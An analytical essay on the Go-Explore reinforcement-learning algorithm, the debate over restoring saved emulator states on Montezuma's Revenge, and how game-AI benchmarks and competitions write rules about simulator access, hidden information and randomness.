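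Joost Huizinga, replying for the team, agreed that the exploration phase resembled an exhaustive search and that the two-phase problem might no longer count as reinforcement learning in the strictest sense. But he pointed out that a search through every combination of player, hazard and item positions would never finish, and he considered the use of cells a main insight.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines access to an environment as reversible if a program can try actions from any state in any order, and irreversible if the program must continue from wherever its last action left it or start a new episode. Researchers usually call reversible access a model, so the critic was right that an emulator whose state can be reloaded amounts to one.

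However, Moerland and colleagues also classify algorithms by what they store. A planner uses a model and stores only a local solution, which covers some of the states for a limited time. An algorithm that permanently stores a solution for all states is reinforcement learning, and it is model-based if it also uses a model. By these definitions, Go-Explore's exploration phase on its own is planning, but the complete algorithm is model-based reinforcement learning because it ends with a network that can choose an action for any screen. Calling the robustification phase "imitation" also leaves out that the network learns from its own score. The critic was therefore wrong about the name but right that Go-Explore belongs in a different class from the model-free agents it had overtaken.

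Go-Explore also has narrower access than a full model would give, because it can return only to states it has already visited. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) study this kind of access in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*. They call it local simulator access and name Go-Explore as an example. They treat it as a separate form of reinforcement learning because it allows mathematical guarantees that no one has proved for the ordinary form.

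Resets can do more than save time, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an agent estimates that an action is worth 5 points, and the action earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The estimate is correct, yet every attempt misses it by 5. The average squared error across attempts is the squared error of the estimate against the true average (here 0) plus the variance of the outcome (here 25), and the agent cannot separate the two from one attempt. In a large environment, an ordinary agent may never see the same state again, but an agent with resets can repeat the action from that state many times, average the results and find that its estimate was correct.

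Mhammedi and colleagues prove that, with resets, an agent can learn from a manageable number of episodes in a broad class of large environments, provided that its set of candidate value functions includes the best one. Existing algorithms without resets need much stronger assumptions. The lack of a guarantee under weaker assumptions does not prove that learning without resets must fail in these environments, but *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) cites theoretical work on settings where learning is provably inefficient without resets and efficient with them.

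These results support the critics' general claim that learning with resets is a different problem, and sometimes a much easier one. They don't show how much resets contributed to Go-Explore's score, since its search ran in a game where each action had only one possible outcome.

### Whose scores belong on the chart

The announcement included a chart of scores on Montezuma's Revenge by year, with Go-Explore far above a series of model-free agents. One commenter said this comparison was unfair and made the earlier methods look weak. Another objected to the scale, which made every other method's score look close to zero.

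Jeff Clune pointed to the failure of earlier planners. He also said researchers had worked so hard on the two games that it was reasonable to show readers the size of the advance. Not all the planners had scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, though. A commenter mentioned one from 2015 that reached 540 points, and Ecoffet and colleagues discuss another, Fractal Monte Carlo, that reached 5,600. Fractal Monte Carlo sends a fixed number of workers out randomly from the current state and periodically replaces the less successful ones with copies of the others. It starts planning from scratch after each real move, so it can wander between the same few places indefinitely. Both scores are far below Go-Explore's, which supports Clune's point that emulator access alone had not been enough.

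Salimans and Chen's work only weakly supports the claim that rivals would have scored higher if they had thought the access fair. Their agent had already used resets to score about twice what Go-Explore first averaged without game knowledge. But it learned from a human demonstration, and they described starting from the demonstration's states as a way to bypass the exploration problem.

Mhammedi and Cohan, at Google Research, provided better evidence in 2026 with GowU, a new search program built around resets. GowU runs groups of game copies, and each copy mostly repeats one action for a short stretch. The program then picks the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties in favour of the state a neural network rates as least familiar. Copies that have lost a life restart from that copy's saved state, and the whole group does so at intervals. If every copy dies, each returns to an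 earlier save. After training with the backward algorithm, GowU's policies averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore.

The gap between those two scores shows that there was plenty of room for improvement once another team accepted resets and tried to use them well. It does not show what rivals could have done in 2018, because five years of other progress separate the scores. GowU also searched with sticky actions switched on, which answers the objection about determinism but not the one about resets.

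Researchers still make the disputed comparison. Mhammedi and Cohan compare GowU with three intrinsic-motivation agents that scored between about 8,000 and 14,500 on Montezuma's Revenge. In the caption, they warn that Go-Explore explored in a deterministic game, but not that GowU and Go-Explore reload saved states while the other three agents learn without reloading. They are open about using resets elsewhere in the paper, but in the abstract they claim a tenfold gain in efficiency over intrinsic motivation without mentioning resets.

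Another of the 2018 objections applies to efficiency claims of this kind. Two commenters asked whether Go-Explore's frame counts included the frames needed to return to each cell. Counts that leave these out are correct as measures of computation, but they are not comparable, as measures of practice, with the counts of agents that have to play their way back. Ecoffet and colleagues later reported how many steps the agent had avoided by loading saved states, which lets readers make a rough correction.

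Other researchers have dealt with the problem by stating whether their methods use such access. *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes its method as broadly an extension of Go-Explore, but claims its record "without using expert demonstrations or resetting to arbitrary states". *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020), which studies text adventure games, recommends comparing agents by the assumptions they make. It lists its own variant of Go-Explore with the agents that need a deterministic simulator, separately from those that work under standard conditions.

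In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) described Montezuma's Revenge as still unsolved by general algorithms, although they knew of Go-Explore's scores. They trained and tested agents under the same conditions, calling this "more in line with realistic tasks". The Go-Explore team had appealed to realism for the opposite conclusion. Both can be right, because a delivery robot may train in a simulator and then have to keep learning on the street.

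### A result and a promise

The team's suggestion that a goal-conditioned policy could replace saved states was still untested in 2018. One commenter said a record requires results under the restrictions everyone else accepted, and that until the team had those results, it only believed it could produce them. Huizinga was optimistic about learning under those restrictions but said that was a separate question from the record.

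One sceptic thought the program would need a separate network for every cell, but others explained that a single network can take the destination as an input. Keeping that network reliable is more difficult. Moerland and colleagues note that an agent may discover a new region and then be unable to return to it after an update to its goal-conditioned policy. Restoring a saved simulator state avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the policy.

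Ecoffet and colleagues thought earlier agents failed because they forgot how to reach promising places, but loading a saved state removes the need to remember the route. The 2018 experiments therefore could not show whether Go-Explore's way of organising exploration would still work if a network had to learn and retain the routes. There was some reason to doubt it, because a system by Dong and colleagues that also stored novel states, and returned to them with a goal-conditioned policy, scored only about 1,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues, who cite this system, suspect that its store of destinations was too small and its test for reaching them too strict. The version of Go-Explore they published in 2021 supplied the missing evidence, but the critics were right to ask for it in 2018.

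### Why a rulebook seems fair

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also relied on an exact model. It used its model more than Go-Explore did because, as Mhammedi and colleagues point out, it simulated moves during its matches as well as in training. When one commenter raised the similarity, another replied that an exact model of Go is just the rules, so assuming one matters little, whereas assuming an exact model of an Atari game is much closer to cheating.

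That reply is incomplete, because an Atari cartridge is also a set of rules. One difference is that both players in a game of Go know the rules and can work through possible moves in their heads. Someone starting Montezuma's Revenge does not know which objects are deadly or when the laser beams switch off, and will probably lose several lives finding out.

The rules of Go determine how the board looks after a move but not how the opponent will reply, so AlphaGo still had to judge which replies were likely. In a deterministic copy of Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the emulator determines everything that follows from the player's actions.

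The most important difference between Go and Montezuma's Revenge is what they test. Go is hard because the player must choose well among legal moves, and knowing the rules doesn't remove that difficulty. Montezuma's Revenge tests exploration, and a program that can return instantly to any place it has found skips part of the exploration.

The contrast with Go only partly supports the critics. A Go program can set up any position, while Go-Explore can load only positions it has already reached by playing, and it never reads the game's code. Anyone who sees Montezuma's Revenge as a planning problem can also reasonably treat the emulator as the rules of the game, as the Arcade Learning Environment already did in its separate rules for planners.

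### Solving the task or measuring the learner

The commenter who distinguished Go from Atari thought the dispute reflected a growing split in the field. Some researchers want to understand how people learn, and care about how much practice an agent needs. Others want to solve practical problems and are happy to run a thousand copies of a simulator at once. The first group keeps the conditions of Montezuma's Revenge strict because they want general agents that make as few assumptions as possible.

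This was a reply to a commenter who complained that reinforcement learning researchers make problems artificially difficult until only their own methods can solve them. The commenter's example was balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard test that a simple conventional controller passes without training. The commenter also said that someone developing computer opponents for a frequently changing online game would benefit from knowing that a search with resets might save orders of magnitude of effort.

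The critics' objections matter little for game testing. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (2022) adapts Go-Explore's exploration phase to find which places a player can reach in a 3D video game, using the game's ability to save and restore its state. It omits robustification because testers need a set of reachable positions rather than a policy.

Another commenter complicated the comparison with people by pointing out that a person brings years of other experience to a new game, and that a baby could not learn it at all. The first commenter accepted this and narrowed the claim to practice on the task itself, but maintained that people do not learn by saving and reloading states.

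The two groups could agree on every fact about Go-Explore and still disagree about how to interpret its score. Suppose a new experiment showed that reaching the same score without resets takes a hundred times as much play. An engineer with a simulator would see a good reason to keep using resets, while a researcher who studies learning would take the amount of play needed without them as the true result, and might conclude that the algorithm learns no faster than its rivals.

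The Go-Explore team, Ecoffet and colleagues, had accepted part of this argument by January 2019. They listed research into how animals and humans learn as one case where an algorithm cannot exploit determinism or resets. Both sides therefore agreed that this kind of research should not use the access. They disagreed about whether a record on Montezuma's Revenge should count as a contribution to that research, which depends on what researchers want the benchmark to measure.

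## How benchmarks have written rules about access

A third position is that any kind of access is acceptable, as long as researchers declare it and compare their scores only with scores obtained the same way. Lehman and colleagues moved towards this position in December 2018, when they called for one version of each task with randomness only in testing and another with randomness throughout. The idea was already familiar, as the Arcade Learning Environment had treated planners and learners separately since 2012. The organisers of several competitions have since written much more detailed rules.

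### Planners and learners on Atari

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare and his co-authors offered the save and restore functions as a way to study planning and model-based learning. They ran separate experiments for planners and learners. The learners trained for 5,000 episodes and were then tested on 500.

Bellemare and his co-authors expected readers to object that a perfect model makes the problem trivial. They answered that with 18 actions and 60 frames per second, checking every possibility one second ahead would take about 10^75 simulated steps. The model still gave planners a large advantage. The planning algorithm UCT scored 290,700 on Asterix, where the best learner scored 987, and on 49 of 55 games the planners beat all the learners and simple baselines. UCT took around 15 seconds to choose each move, so a five-minute game of 3,600 moves needed about 15 hours of computing.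 One table in the paper compares planners with learners, but its columns are labelled so readers can see which scores relied on the emulator.

These rules were not designed for a program like Go-Explore, which restores states during training and then plays without doing so. They were also less strict about reading memory than about restoring saved states. One of the five learning agents read the console's RAM instead of the screen, and its scores appear beside those of the screen-based agents. The benchmark therefore treated reading memory as a choice of input and looking ahead in the emulator as a different problem.

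### What the sticky-action standard covered

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions in 2017 as a standard for training and evaluation. Their paper helps settle a later disagreement between Joost Huizinga and one of Go-Explore's critics about what sticky actions were for. Huizinga was right about the purpose. Machado and colleagues wanted to distinguish robust, closed-loop policies from memorised sequences, and they tried not to make the games harder for algorithms that didn't exploit determinism. But the critic was right that the proposal covered training, so a search in a deterministic emulator did not comply with it.

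The paper also warned about no-op starts, which the Go-Explore team used a year later. Memorising algorithms such as the Brute still do well under them, and in Freeway the initial delay has no effect.

Another of the paper's recommendations suits Go-Explore even less. Machado and colleagues wanted researchers to report an agent's average score over the last games of training, and used the last 100 in their own benchmark. If agents were scored in a separate test instead, they warned, an agent could train in a "purely exploratory mode", scoring badly, and start playing well only when the test began. They called this an interesting problem, but said that reinforcement learning normally expects an agent to keep improving with experience. Go-Explore's search is very close to this purely exploratory training.

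The main text of the 2018 paper calls for randomness in training but has no rule about whether a learning agent may restore saved game states. It mentions the emulator as an exact model only in a review of planning research.

The proposal was also only a recommendation, and no organisation checked papers against it, so the Go-Explore team could miss it. The team later admitted that it had.

### The exclusion of Agent57

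By the time of their *Nature* paper, Ecoffet and colleagues were excluding other researchers' results that did not meet the sticky-action standard, including those of DeepMind's Agent57. They also left out work that reported only the highest score of a whole run. They took the previous records from 23 algorithms and variants in seven papers.

The exclusion affected what the team could claim. In the abstract, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that Go-Explore had solved every Atari game that was still unsolved, defining these as games on which no algorithm had outperformed humans under current community standards. Without the requirement to follow those standards, Agent57's results would have left no game unsolved. The team also listed the previous record on Pitfall as zero, and explained in a footnote that some algorithms, including Agent57, had scored points there without sticky actions. They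 added that even ignoring the difference in test conditions, the two programs had reached the milestone at effectively the same time and by very different methods.

It was reasonable to separate the test scores, given how much Go-Explore's own networks had lost when they first faced sticky actions. But the standard that Ecoffet and colleagues cited was meant for training as well as testing, and they enforced only the part about testing. Their search ran without randomness, which fits their view that only the finished policy has to cope with it. They were open about how they trained, but a reader who sees "community-defined standards" in the paper could easily assume that Go-Explore met all of them.

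### Two tracks for the same games

The General Video Game AI competition, or GVGAI, began in 2014 and tests programs on simple arcade-style games they have not seen before. It has separate tracks for programs with and without a simulator. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules of both.

In the planning track, a program can copy the current state of the game and try out actions on the copy. Many of the games involve chance, so the result on the copy may differ from what happens in the real game. The program has 40 milliseconds to choose each move. If it takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, it forfeits the move, and if it takes longer, the organisers disqualify it. The time limit restricts how much a program can gain from the simulator, whereas UCT had 15 seconds per move on Atari, which was practically unrestricted.

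Programs in GVGAI's learning track cannot copy the game. Programs in both tracks receive the positions of objects, the player's health and resources, and a history of collisions. Getting this information directly from the simulator would count as memory reading on Atari, but every GVGAI entrant receives it, so it gives nobody an advantage within a track.

The results of the 2018 learning track include a planner called OLETS for comparison, without a rank. On the three hidden levels of the first game, OLETS scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1. DQN, a sample learning agent that the organisers supplied, scored 61.5, −1 and 0.3. DQN did well on the first level because it had trained on a very similar one. The ban on copying the game therefore didn't stop an agent from benefiting from training on a similar level, and this was apparent only from the scores on the other two levels.

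GVGAI also shows that having many divisions can leave some with so few entrants that winning them means little. The 2018 learning track attracted two entries, both from the same group, and a program that pressed buttons at random came third.

### Free training and restricted tests

Other competitions barely regulate training but control the test. In OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), agents had to play unfamiliar levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games. Contestants could train on any environments or data. OpenAI supplied recordings of people completing levels, so that agents could start practising from random points in them. The contest therefore allowed arbitrary resets in training several months before the argument over Go-Explore.

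The test was stricter. Each agent had a million steps on each level, about 18 hours of play, and could keep learning during that time. The underlying benchmark, described in *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), did not allow agents to use special functions to restart early. An episode ended only when Sonic finished the level, lost a life or reached 4,500 steps. A million steps allow about 222 attempts of that length, and an agent that could abandon hopeless attempts would fit in many more. The score was an average over all attempts, including the early failures, so an agent that needed a lot of practice on a new level scored lower. Agents could not carry over anything they learned from one test level to another.

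Testing on new levels also reduces the value of privileged access in training. Nichol and colleagues complained that reinforcement learning researchers tend to "train on the test set" by testing agents on the same games they trained on. Restoring states is so useful on Montezuma's Revenge in large part because Go-Explore's search explores the same rooms that the policy will face in the test. If the test used unseen rooms, a route found by reloading would be useful only for the general skills a network could learn from it.

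The contest also had a technical barrier to access. Contestants submitted their agents as Docker containers, self-contained software packages that the organisers could run on their own machines. As a result, the winning team had to change how it gave its agent a bonus for reaching new places. According to BestHub's *How We Won OpenAI’s Retro Contest*, a repost of the team's account, the game's internal state was unavailable in the test. The team instead used visual cues, which OpenAI describes as a perceptual hash, a short code that identifies what the screen looks like.

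During the contest, teams saw their scores and videos of their agents on a set of public test levels. They submitted about 20 times each on average, so they could tune their agents to those levels. For the final ranking, OpenAI tested the top ten on 11 new levels, three times each with different random seeds, and the order changed only a little.

The NetHack Challenge of 2021 also placed no restrictions on training, and contestants used their own hardware and any method they liked. In the test, agents could act only through the standard interface. The organisers ran the test and chose the starting characters and random seeds. NetHack generates each game's dungeon from its seed, so a team that knew the seeds could have planned its routes in advance.

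Contestants could also write a bot by hand instead of training one. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that handwritten bots beat the neural networks by a large margin, although no entry came close to winning the game. The ranking is good evidence of which programs played NetHack best, but not of how much practice a learning agent needs, because the rules did not limit practice.

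AIcrowd's competition on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, allowed 8 million training steps in each environment. A step limit makes the amount of training easier to compare, but it still favours agents that reload saved states, because they use no steps returning to them. To make the comparison fair, the organisers would have to forbid reloading or count the steps it saves towards the limit.

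### Hidden information in StarCraft

In StarCraft, the main concern is access to hidden information rather than saved states, because players cannot normally see enemy units outside their own units' view. Programs play through BWAPI, an interface that hides those enemy units by default. A programmer can change this setting unless the tournament software enforces it, and BWAPI displays a notice of any change when the match begins.

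GIST CILab's *2023 Rules* (2023), written for an annual competition between StarCraft programs, forbid switching on the full map. They also forbid programs from basing decisions on the game's random seed, which could reveal where the opponent starts, though programs may log it. Another rule bans reading files that the tournament software updates during a match, which addresses an early version of the problem of agents accessing their own grading state.

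A program can gain privileged information even when the map is hidden. AIST (2018), another StarCraft tournament, also prohibits drawing conclusions from the identification numbers of units and players. Some of these numbers are not random, so a program could use them to detect that the opponent is preparing an early attack or to work out where the opponent started. The interface supplies the numbers for ordinary purposes, so hiding only the units would leave the numbers visible.

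The organisers of the 2023 competition could enter their own programs, so the rules also had to guard against their inside knowledge. Every entrant submits a secret number, and the organisers combine all the numbers into the seed that selects the maps, so nobody can predict the seed without knowing every number. Before accepting other people's programs, the organisers also send out checksums of their own entries, short codes that would change if they altered a file. All entrants must disclose their source code, which the organisers publish after the contest.

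The rules also have to specify which bugs in the game are acceptable. Both tournaments allow "mineral walk", a trick for moving units through obstacles, but forbid using "gas walk", a similar trick, to get through blocked entrances. AIST permits "stacked recall", but GIST CILab bans it. Organisers make such choices by convention. The Go-Explore team had to make a similar choice when it discarded routes that exploited the treasure-room bug.

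### Rules for language-model players

The Orak Game Agent Challenge 2025 tested language-model agents on Super Mario, Pokémon Red, StarCraft II and the number puzzle 2048. It had two divisions, one for models of up to 10 billion parameters and one open to any model. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* explains how the organisers decided which scores counted.

The organisers disqualified entries that contained routes or coordinates written specifically for the public test, added new high-level actions or used forbidden outside tools. They also set an agent's score for a game to zero if it used its language model too little. The winner of the open division lost its Super Mario score under this rule. One of Go-Explore's critics had objected that the program did not really do reinforcement learning, and the organisers' rule addressed a similar objection with a measurable threshold.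 Similar questions about what the harness contributes arise when language models play Pokémon outside competitions.

The challenge's own scoring also had a fault. Before confirming the results, the organisers changed how Pokémon resets so that it clears the milestone counters between episodes. If those counters are not cleared, an agent may receive credit in one episode for progress it made in an earlier one, even if it did nothing improper.

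### The rules side by side

The table compares the main designs. "Test" includes any learning that an agent does during its scored games.

| Benchmark | Saved states | Memory and hidden information | Randomness and seeds | Limits apply to | Form of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari planners, 2012 | Allowed before every move | Emulator state available | Deterministic | Test | Written protocol |
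| Atari learners, 2012 | No model of the game | RAM allowed as input | Deterministic | Training and test | Written protocol |
| Atari recommendations, 2017 | No rule for learners in the main text | Screen is the usual input | Sticky actions | Training and test | Recommendation, with a software setting |
| GVGAI planning | Copying allowed, 40 ms per move | Object data supplied | Many games involve chance | Test | Software interface and time limit |
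| GVGAI learning | No copying | Object data supplied | Many games involve chance | Test, and training in 2017 | Software interface |
| Retro Contest, 2018 | Free in training, no early restarts in test | Internal state unavailable in test | Randomly delayed actions, several seeds in the final | Test | Written rule and technical barrier |
| NetHack Challenge, 2021 | Free in training, standard interface only in test | Structured game data supplied | Organisers choose the seeds | Test | Written rule and controlled evaluation |
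| StarCraft, GIST CILab, 2023 | Not mentioned | Full map banned | Decisions may not use the seed | Tournament games | Written rule, with published source code |
| Orak, 2025 | Only the supplied actions | Text and screen data supplied | Hidden test cases | Test | Review of entries and a usage threshold |

### What rules and barriers fail to stop

A written rule works only if entrants know about it and someone can detect a violation. StarCraft organisers can inspect source code, but to spot a violation they have to realise that something as ordinary as a unit's identification number reveals information.

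A technical barrier does not depend on entrants' knowledge or honesty. Organisers have to build one deliberately, because the agent and the simulator usually run together in one program, as edu-ai's *aiVLE Gym* explains. An agent's code can call the simulator's save function as easily as it can choose a move. The organisers of Pommerman, a competition based on a multiplayer game, avoid this by running each agent in its own container. According to Pommerman's *Rules and Submission*, the agent receives observations over a network connection and sends back an action. It has no direct connection to the simulator's other functions.

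Even this kind of barrier only controls what the agent can request. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes an Atari environment that runs on a separate server, where one setting determines whether the server sends the screen or the contents of RAM. The agent can't read memory without permission, but the researcher can grant it in a single line, so a reader still has to know how the researcher configured the server.

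Restricting access to a simulator's internals does not prevent an agent from exploiting the game itself. During work on the Retro Contest, OpenAI found that a trained policy had learned to slip through the walls of a level using only the ordinary buttons, which let it get further to the right and earn more points.

Adding randomness does not reliably stop memorisation. The Sonic benchmark delayed each action by one frame with probability 0.25, which is milder than sticky actions on Atari, where the old action can persist for several frames. One of the sample programs, JERK, ignored the screen. It tried sequences of moves and replayed the most successful ones more and more often. JERK averaged 1,904 points, more than the 1,489 scored by a neural network trained from scratch with Proximal Policy Optimization but less than the 2,749 scored by Rainbow, another learning algorithm.

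One contestant improved JERK by hand. *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (edchentech, 2018) gives a best single run of 4,308 on the public test levels. This is not directly comparable with the winner's 4,692, which came from the new levels in the final. OpenAI concluded from the success of general learning methods that "one can't cheat through this problem". The top results support that, but JERK did fairly well without looking at the game.

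### Where Go-Explore would belong

Separate divisions would have prevented much of the argument over the 2018 chart, because the announcement could not have presented Go-Explore's lead over Random Network Distillation simply as progress on one task.

The two versions that Lehman and colleagues proposed differ only in randomness, so they would not have resolved the critics' main objection. GowU, which searched with both resets and sticky actions, would be in the same division as Random Network Distillation, which never reloads the game.

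A scheme with a division for every combination of access would be unmanageable, because allowing or forbidding each of the four kinds separately in training and in testing gives 256 combinations. A more practical scheme would require researchers to declare all four kinds but have separate divisions only for differences that greatly affect scores. State restoration during training is a strong candidate for a separate division on Montezuma's Revenge, but a much weaker one in a contest like OpenAI's, where agents have to learn new levels under test conditions.

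Separate divisions also don't show how impressive a record is. In November 2018, Go-Explore would have ranked first among programs that restored states and used no human demonstration, but that division would have had very little competition.

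## How much of the result comes from restoring states

State restoration deserves its own benchmark division only if it changes scores substantially. The Go-Explore team described it as a way to save time, while critics suspected that it replaced part of the skill being tested. These views overlap, because if reloading saves enough time, it lets a search reach places it otherwise couldn't on a realistic budget.

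### A chain of ten steps

Suppose a game has ten steps. At each step the player chooses from four actions, only one of which is right, and any wrong action ends the episode. The only reward comes after the tenth step.

A program that plays at random from the start has to make ten correct choices in a row, which takes an average of 4^10, or 1,048,576, episodes. Most episodes end within a step or two, so this comes to about 1.4 million steps.

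A program that saves the furthest state it has reached and reloads it after every mistake needs an average of four tries for each of the ten actions, or 40 steps in total. If the program can't reload but remembers which actions worked, it can replay them from the start. Each try at the first action then takes one step, each try at the second takes two, and so on, for a total of 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 steps.

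Remembering the right actions cuts the work from 1.4 million steps to 220, a factor of more than 6,000. Reloading saved states cuts it further, from 220 steps to 40, a factor of 5.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from remembering the actions, which a program can do without a save function if the game is deterministic.

Reloading matters more in longer games. For a chain of N steps, reloading takes 4N steps and replaying takes 2N(N + 1), which is (N + 1)/2 times as many. That ratio is about 50 for a chain of 100 steps and about 500 for a chain of 1,000.

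Restoring states also matters more when the game is random. If each step has a 25% chance of killing the player even when it chooses correctly, a program that reloads succeeds on 3 tries in 16 and needs about 53 steps to finish. A program that replays often dies on the way back to the furthest point it had reached, and needs about 910 steps. The advantage of reloading grows from a factor of 5.5 to about 17.

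Both programs end up with the same list of ten actions, which works from the start only 5.6% of the time (0.75^10). Repeated failures during replay show this low success rate, but the program that reloads never has to complete more than one step in a row, so its total of 53 steps makes the game look easier than it is.

### What replaying would have cost

Go-Explore's search always reloaded saved states. In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues calculated how many game frames the search would have needed if it had replayed its routes instead. The last column of the table divides the second count by the first.

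| Milestone in the exploration phase | Game frames with reloading | Game frames with replaying | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge with game knowledge, level 1 | 58 million | 1.5 billion | 26 |
| Level 2 | 104 million | 4.3 billion | 41 |
| Level 3 | 173 million | 12 billion | 69 |
| Level 5 | 305 million | 38 billion | 125 |
| Level 10 | 561 million | 139 billion | 248 |
| Montezuma's Revenge without game knowledge, level 1 | 640 million | 33 billion | 52 |
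| Pitfall with game knowledge, 47,534 points | 794 million | 100.8 billion | 127 |

The factor grows with depth, as in the chain, because routes get longer while bursts of exploration do not. Each average includes only the runs that reached the milestone, and only 38% of the runs with game knowledge finished level 10.

Level 3 is the most informative row, since the later levels nearly repeat it. Replaying would have taken 12 billion frames to finish level 3, and other researchers had already trained agents on up to 22 billion frames without finishing level 1. With game knowledge, the search could therefore have got through the whole game without the save function, using a number of frames that the field already considered normal. The search reached the end of level 3 in 6.8 hours on one 22-core machine. Replaying would have taken up to 69 times as long, or about 20 days. This is an upper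 limit because replaying adds emulator time but doesn't add to the time the program spends managing its archive.

Reloading looks much less like a convenience in deeper searches. Reaching level 10 took about 70 hours, and replaying would have taken 248 times as long, or about two years. The complete Pitfall experiment ran for 4 billion frames and would have needed more than a trillion with replaying. A research team could in principle have used more machines, but it probably wouldn't have run the experiment 40 times, as the Go-Explore team did.

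These figures leave out the robustification phase and apply only to a deterministic game.

The same accounting affects the 2021 paper's comparison with DeepMind's Agent57. Go-Explore used 30 billion frames per game, or 40 billion for one of them, while Agent57 used 100 billion. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that it is fair to leave out the frames Go-Explore skipped by reloading, since almost anyone who applies it in practice will have a simulator that can reload. But about 20 billion of the 30 billion frames came from exploration. If replaying had multiplied these by 52, as it would have for the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 2019, the total would have been around a trillion. This estimate is rough because the later search differed in several ways, but it is enough to reverse the comparison. Go-Explore needed less computation than Agent57, but it would probably have needed at least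 as many frames without reloading.

### Planners with the same access

Restoring states does not seem to be enough to solve Montezuma's Revenge. UCT, Fractal Monte Carlo and the planner from 2015 could all restore the emulator's state, as Go-Explore could, but their scores ranged from 0 to 5,600. In the 2021 experiments, Go-Explore's exploration phase averaged 24,758 without game knowledge, before any network had trained on its routes. The comparison is uneven because nobody gave the programs equal computing time.

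The ability to restore states is not enough to make a search short. Suppose a wrong action in the chain no longer ends the episode but leads into another corridor that looks just as promising, and the player discovers the mistake only after step ten. A program without a save function would need about 10.5 million steps to try all 1,048,576 routes from the start. A program that reloads at every fork can share the early steps between routes, but it still needs about 1.4 million steps to try them all. It needed only 40 in the original chain because the game immediately shows there which saved state is worth keeping.

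Montezuma's Revenge awards few points, so a program needs another measure of progress. UCT searches for unfamiliar states while planning but chooses its move by points alone, and the nearest points are usually too far ahead for its search to reach. Fractal Monte Carlo also considers novelty when choosing a move, and it measures how different two screens are, not just whether they match. Ecoffet and colleagues think this is partly why it reaches the first few rewards. Neither method keeps a lasting record of where it has been, and UCT discards what it explored after each move.

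Go-Explore's cells and archive provide a record of where the search has been. The planners' scores support the team's view that the cells and archive account for much of the result, but they don't show how well either would work without restoring saved states.

### Returning by playing

Ecoffet and colleagues' policy-based version of Go-Explore provides more direct evidence. It keeps the archive but can't restore saved states, so a neural network has to play its way back to each cell. Sticky actions are on throughout training.

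In early experiments, this goal-conditioned policy did badly when the program gave it a distant cell as its goal, so the program leads it along the best recorded route one cell at a time. The policy gets a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell or any of the nine after it, which lets it take shortcuts, and a reward of 3 for reaching the last cell on the route. If it takes too long, the program makes the policy's choices more random until it makes progress again. The policy also trains on recordings of successful routes, because at first it rarely gets past a difficult obstacle.

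Once the network arrives, the program chooses with equal probability between two ways of exploring. It either presses random buttons, as in the original version, or gives the network new goals, often neighbouring cells that may not be in the archive yet.

This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. Both scores beat the previous records under sticky actions. The program also beat the human expert average on Montezuma's Revenge, but not on Pitfall, where experts average 47,821. Its scores were still rising when training ended.

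These results show that a learned policy can take the place of saved states, which critics doubted in 2018. Ecoffet and colleagues say the results demonstrate that Go-Explore's performance is "not merely a result of its ability to leverage ...". That wording is justified, because an agent can beat the earlier records by a wide margin without restoring states, at least when the researchers design its cells using knowledge of the game.

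Results from two related systems support this. Liu and colleagues' earlier system also kept a record of places and used learned skills to travel between them. Ecoffet and colleagues report that it scored 12,500 on Montezuma's Revenge and 15,000 on Pitfall, using game knowledge and a deterministic test. Guo and colleagues' method returns to earlier places by following recorded routes. After 3.2 billion frames, policy-based Go-Explore scored about 18,000 points higher than it on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 higher on Pitfall, even though Guo and colleagues tested it without sticky actions.

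The save function's contribution is harder to measure. With game knowledge, the version that restores states scored about 18 times as much as the policy-based version on Montezuma's Revenge and 5 times as much on Pitfall. The near-copies of level 3 inflate the first ratio. The comparison is also uneven because the policy-based version's games of Montezuma's Revenge ended at the first lost life, to avoid an emulator bug, while the other version could use all its lives.

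The policy-based version also had considerably less training. The version that restores states trained each final policy on routes from ten searches of a billion frames each, then used another 10 billion frames for robustification on Montezuma's Revenge and 15 billion on Pitfall. Its totals were 20 and 25 billion frames, not counting those it skipped by reloading.

The policy-based version, however, explored better when it gave the network new goals, which eventually uncovered about four times as many cells as taking random actions, because the network could reuse skills it had already learned. The journeys also uncovered about twice as many cells as random exploration did after arrival. A program that reloads states skips these journeys and the discoveries made along the way, so the frame counts for replaying probably overstate what a learning agent loses by having to travel.

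Ecoffet and colleagues therefore removed one advantage and added another in the same experiment. To isolate the effect of restoration, they would have had to compare versions that explored in the same way, trained for the same number of frames and differed only in how they returned.

The Go-Explore robotics experiment has a similar limitation. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors, and earned a reward only if it succeeded. Go-Explore's search, which restored saved simulator states, found a solution for every shelf within 20 million frames. A comparison agent received a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells, defined as in Go-Explore. After a billion frames, it had found no reward and only a fraction of the cells.

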